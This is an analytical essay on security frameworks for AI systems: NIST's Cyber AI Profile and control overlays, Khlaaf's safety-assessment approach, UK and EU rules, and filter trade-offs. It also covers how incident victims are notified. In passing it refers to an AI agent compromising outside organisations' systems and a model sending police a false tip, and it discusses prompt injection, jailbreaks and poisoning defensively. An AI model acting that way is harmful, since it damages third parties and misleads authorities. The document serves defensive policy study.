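The executive's main criticism in TechRadar is that the October practices leave out the victims. The practices are written for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, with a note that they may also apply to those that deploy them. None of the outside organisations on the executive's list was training or evaluating such an agent when the incident affected it. Another criticism in the article is that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems.

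The criticism is partly fair. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. But the practices include no response plan for those notified. The executive suggests mostly ordinary security measures: giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, keeping logs that the agent can't reach, publishing a contact address for notifications, and searching for anything an intruding agent left behind. Mitiga sells security, so the executive has an interest in companies buying more of it, but these measures would also help against human intruders. After the break-in, which started on a Saturday, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, reported the attack to the police and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within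 minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to require suppliers to report incidents and provide evidence. That would help the refund shop, which has a contract with its model's supplier, but not the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from a model they presumably had no contract for. People without a contract have to rely on the law or on the developer's goodwill. The essay in AI as Normal Technology argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent such incidents, but victims can make a claim only after learning whose agent was responsible.

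Faster reporting can lead to false alarms. When OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the company had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. A warning to every company its agents might have reached would have made many of them search for an intrusion that had not happened. Still, an early notice marked as uncertain is useful to a company whose logs will soon expire. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants reporting times to fall dramatically and thinks this will require continuous monitoring, Antena 3 reports. A US Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. The effect of any such deadline depends on when it starts to run. If it runs from detection, a developer that is slow to detect an incident could meet the deadline and still tell the police about a false tip more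 than ten weeks late.

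## Extending existing security frameworks or writing new ones

NIST plans to deal with AI incidents by revising its existing guidance, but experts disagree about whether this approach suits the rest of cyber risk management. Some want to extend the processes security staff already use, while others think AI systems need their own methods.

### The case for extending existing processes

People who favour extending existing frameworks point out that an AI system is software. In August 2023 Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA argued that AI developers should therefore make their products secure by design, as the agency was already urging other software makers to do. This means building in security from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. The maker of the refund assistant could, for example, ship the payment tool with a low limit already set. The argument holds for the payment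 tool and the server, but it leaves open how to build a model that strangers can't manipulate.

Existing frameworks are also meant to cover new classes of vulnerability, according to Musser and colleagues, who write that a company can already analyse attacks on AI with standard methods. The shop did this when it used the expected-loss calculation to compare a filter with retraining.

Many break-ins still rely on old weaknesses, such as the unpatched systems in the NSA's advice, and a company that built a separate process for AI might take staff away from fixing them. But Musser and colleagues warn that the many easily exploited flaws in ordinary software are no reason to put off dealing with flaws in AI.

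The majority at the 2022 workshop who opposed separate processes wanted researchers and companies to experiment with extending the existing ones, which implies that nobody had yet shown how well this would work. But they cautioned companies against making their security teams responsible for AI without extra training and resources. Spring helped to organise the workshop, so CISA's argument and the workshop's conclusion are not entirely independent.

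Musser and colleagues wanted security to be part of every stage of development, because some choices are hard to reverse. For example, most machine learning libraries by default prepare images with functions that are open to attack. Safer functions exist, but a developer who switches to them after training may have to retrain the model substantially. Conventional developers face a similar problem when they discover late that a program's basic design is insecure.

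### The case for methods built around harm

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that developers were borrowing security methods for a purpose those methods could not serve. She started from the distinction between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system.

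In threat modelling, security staff work out who might attack a system, what the attackers want and how they could get in. The method is poorly suited to harms that have no attacker. For example, a shop's AI assistant may refuse refunds more often to customers who write in poor English. Nobody has broken in, stolen data or altered anything, so a threat model gives the shop no reason to look for the problem.

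Khlaaf has a similar objection to severity scores such as CVSS. They rate individual vulnerabilities without examining the design as a whole. Their results are also subjective, a complaint that applies to conventional software too.

Khlaaf also thinks AI developers misuse the term "red-teaming". In conventional security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers often use the word for probing a model for harmful answers and then updating it, which she considers closer to stress testing. This matters to buyers because a supplier may have red-teamed its model in the second sense without checking whether anyone would notice a real attack.

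Khlaaf doesn't think safety engineering can be transferred unchanged either. Some of its methods were designed for hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they are caused by the design and continue until someone changes it. Engineers normally make software safer with methods such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. These methods don't carry over well to a model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Setting a tolerable level of risk is also difficult when nobody can estimate how often new kinds of failure will occur.

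Khlaaf proposes starting with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in bad weather. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf would assess a general-purpose model separately for each use, list the hazards in that use, and rate each by its probability and severity.

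The shop could define the assistant's domain as emails in English, from account holders, about orders under £100 from the past 30 days. Everything else would go to a clerk. To check for the language problem, the shop could send the assistant pairs of emails that make the same claim, one in fluent English and one in broken English. This test would take little effort and would find a harm that a threat model would probably miss.

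The method is less helpful against fraud, because a fraudster who falsely reports a broken mug, in fluent English and from his own account, stays inside the domain. Khlaaf's paper also does not cover how to estimate likelihood, so her ratings depend on the same uncertain number as the expected-loss formula. She accepts that companies still need threat models for attacks, and suggests using them inside a wider safety assessment.

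The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Musser and colleagues were discussing violations of a security policy, while Khlaaf was discussing harm of any kind. Several workshop participants even thought that AI vulnerabilities resemble algorithmic bias more than software flaws in some respects, and the workshop recommended consulting people who study bias. The two sides still disagree about whether security should be one part of a safety assessment or AI should be one more subject for the security team. In a small company the same person will do both jobs, but in a large one the choice may determine whether anyone investigates an AI system's refusals of customers who write poor English.

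Processes that assume every flaw can be fixed are a separate problem, because they affect attacks too. Conventional frameworks treat a flaw that nobody can remove as an exception, but people who work on models need guidance for when such flaws are normal.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The most detailed attempt to extend an existing framework is NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which NIST has since renamed the Cyber SI Profile. It builds on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping software maintained. The outcomes are grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile keeps all 106 outcomes and adds notes on AI. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, hopes it will help organisations to "augment what they are already doing" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *NIST Releases Draft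 AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*).

Megas and colleagues divide the notes into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, such as the refund assistant. "Defend" covers using AI in security work, for instance to sort the shop's alerts. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing emails to the shop's clerks.

Each outcome has a proposed priority in each area. A 1 is high priority, a 2 is moderate and a 3 is foundational, meaning important but less urgent. The ratings don't indicate how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call them subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

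Some of the notes are useful because they identify practical differences. Security staff normally learn of new threats from vendors and government alerts, but Megas and colleagues point out that new jailbreaks and prompt injections are more likely to appear first in AI research journals. They also note that when a service fetches records through a database query, its owner can tightly control what it returns, but this is harder when the service searches by meaning.

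The profile is still unfinished. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and held a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after the one from December 2025. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in January wanted the profile to stay stable over time, use consistent terms and include worked use cases. Stability and worked use cases conflict to some extent, because general advice stays valid for longer but a worked example is easier to follow.

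The profile is voluntary, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. American law leaves room for one. Musser and colleagues noted in 2023 that no comprehensive law set clear security duties for most companies, and that courts had decided very few cases on their merits.

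### Vulnerability management, line by line

The table lists eight of the framework's outcomes that relate to finding and fixing flaws. The two number columns show the draft's proposed priorities for securing AI systems and for resisting attackers who use AI.

| Outcome the profile keeps | Secure | Thwart | What the draft adds for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, validate and record vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | New kinds of flaw to track, such as adversarial inputs |
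| Record the likelihood and impact of attacks | 1 | 1 | New risks to consider, including data poisoning, data leakage and feedback loops that amplify errors |
| Use these estimates to set priorities | 3 | 2 | Standard practices apply |
| Choose, plan and track responses | 3 | 1 | Standard practices apply |
| Manage changes and exceptions | 2 | 1 | A warning that even small changes can create risks that only testing will reveal |
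| Handle reports of vulnerabilities | 3 | 1 | Standard practices apply |
| Maintain, replace and remove software | 3 | 1 | A general reminder to patch AI frameworks and libraries |
| Build in resilience | 2 | 2 | A warning that older models may share a flaw, and that a resistant new one may be hard to build |

Suppose the shop learns that a certain kind of email causes its assistant to pay. Under the first two outcomes, it would record the flaw as an adversarial input and estimate the damage. It would then have to choose between a filter, retraining, a lower payment limit and withdrawal. The draft adds no guidance on this choice. It discusses the difficulty of repairing a model only under resilience, where it says that going back to the previous model may not help.

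Standard practice includes mitigating and accepting risk, so the entry on responses isn't wrong. But the shop's choice between a filter and withdrawal depended on how many honest customers the filter blocked and how quickly fraudsters learned to get around it. A network administrator deciding when to install a patch rarely has to estimate either. The entry on vulnerability reports is unconvincing for a similar reason. Standard disclosure practice sets a publication date on the assumption that a patch will follow.

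A task's priority also depends on its purpose. Maintaining software gets a 3 for securing AI but a 1, a higher priority, for resisting attackers who use AI, because those attackers may exploit old flaws faster. A company that read only the "Secure" column could wrongly conclude that ordinary patching can wait. NIST has asked reviewers whether it should present the three areas separately, and the risk of this mistake is a good reason to keep them together.

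### Control overlays for particular systems

The profile describes outcomes but mostly leaves open how to achieve them. For specific measures, American agencies and many companies use NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, such as reviewing accounts regularly or keeping certain logs. NIST groups the controls into baselines, which are standard selections for systems of different importance. A control overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance.

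NIST proposed a series of these overlays for AI, called COSAiS, in August 2025. The five planned overlays are for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The refund assistant would need the one for single agents, and perhaps the one for predictive AI to cover its filter. NIST says organisations could use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

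An overlay could turn a vague outcome into something an auditor can check. For example, the profile recommends limiting an agent's access to networks according to least privilege, and an overlay might specify who approves each permission, how often someone reviews it and what the log must contain. This detail would help a company with no AI specialists. But it would also go out of date sooner, and staff might follow the list without considering whether it suits their system.

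NIST has made slow progress on its overlays. It had aimed to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it issued only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers the general method and predictive AI. In October it renamed the project COSIS to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence". In early December the outline was still the newest overlay document on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Starting with predictive AI makes sense because researchers have studied attacks on classifiers the longest, but it leaves owners of agents, who arguably need the help most, without an overlay.

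### British and European rules

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It has 13 principles, most of them familiar from conventional security, such as tracking assets, securing the supply chain and monitoring the system. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223.

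The code deals with repair more directly than NIST's draft. It tells developers to provide security updates where possible, and to plan how to mitigate the risk where they can't. They should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. The refund shop's supplier therefore couldn't rely on last year's tests after changing the model. The code doesn't specify how well a mitigation has to work before the supplier may keep selling the product.

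Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but only for high-risk systems. These include some systems used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring, so the article would probably cover the hospital's prescribing agent but not the refund assistant. Once the duties apply, high-risk systems will need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers will have to address attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, where appropriate.

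Article 15 puts accuracy and security in the same provision, which makes sense for AI models because improving one can reduce the other, but it gives no figure for either. A hospital's supplier might have to choose between a model that is right 94 per cent of the time but easy to manipulate and one that is right 90 per cent of the time but harder to manipulate. Either could be "appropriate", depending on who can send text to the system and whether a doctor checks its answers. Technical standards could narrow the range of acceptable choices, although a single threshold would be hard to justify for systems as different as a prescribing agent and a credit scorer.

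### Whether any framework settles the trade-offs

Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that security and performance clearly can conflict, but they knew of no established process for weighing them. They listed the obstacles: measuring the size of a trade-off, finding the options, involving the people affected, and describing how much of one goal an organisation gives up for another. They also asked how a company should decide whether to take a vulnerable system offline or leave it running with mitigations, but left the question to risk managers.

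The newer frameworks mostly recommend that organisations consider the question. Megas and colleagues write that each organisation should judge mitigations by its own needs and risk tolerance, since the trade-offs may differ between environments. They recommend adding AI to formal risk-tolerance statements and updating these regularly. Such a statement might limit the shop's fraud losses to £10,000 a month, but it wouldn't specify how many honest customers the shop may turn away to stay under that limit.

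The draft's advice on measuring performance is more practical. It warns that accuracy alone can be misleading and that organisations should decide which errors matter most to them. For a filter, recall is the share of attacks it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked messages that really are attacks. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose filter A has 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall, and filter B has 60 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. Both have an F1 score of 72 per cent. If the shop receives 100 attacks, filter A blocks 60 of them and about 7 honest customers, while filter B blocks 90 attacks and 60 honest customers. Filter B stops 30 more attacks but turns away about 53 more customers, so it is better only if an average attack costs the shop more than about 1.8 times as much as wrongly blocking a customer.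 As Megas and colleagues warn, the F1 score hides this trade-off, but they don't explain how to work out the relative costs.

NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 and now under revision, states that analysis can show a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. Under the framework, organisations should resolve trade-offs transparently and be able to justify their decisions.

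The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by requiring providers of high-risk systems to record in their technical documentation any trade-offs they made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. For example, a regulator could see that a hospital's supplier had accepted a less robust model to gain four points of accuracy, and ask why. But this requirement still doesn't provide a method for making such decisions.

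None of these frameworks therefore supplies the process that was missing in 2023, although they give organisations more places to record their decisions. Conventional IT has no universal formula either, but it has an established routine. Staff test a patch, schedule it for a quiet evening, prepare to undo it, and get a manager to sign a temporary exception if they have to delay. The shop could use a similar exception form for its assistant, adding the expected fraud, the number of honest customers blocked and a date for measuring both again. A framework could reasonably require such a form, but it couldn't set the number of customers a shop should be willing to lose, because that depends on the shop's profits and reputation.

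### What organisations report doing

Surveys suggest that more organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share of respondents with a process for doing this rose from 37 per cent in the World Economic Forum's Global Cybersecurity Outlook for 2025, produced with the consultancy Accenture, to 64 per cent in the 2026 edition. The respondents weren't a random sample, and Accenture sells security services. A one-page questionnaire for suppliers would also count as much as weeks of red-teaming.

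The Ponemon Institute surveyed 600 organisations for IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the research. Thirteen per cent of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. This supports the view that old weaknesses still matter. But 13 per cent is only about 78 organisations, and we can't tell how much the controls would have helped without knowing how many of the others also lacked them. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common AI breaches are.

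Published policies may be better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, because anyone can check them. Most of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had published no rules for reporting AI flaws. Their study and the two surveys covered different organisations and questions, so the results don't contradict each other. A company can have a process for assessing the AI tools it buys even if the vendor has published no way to report flaws in them.
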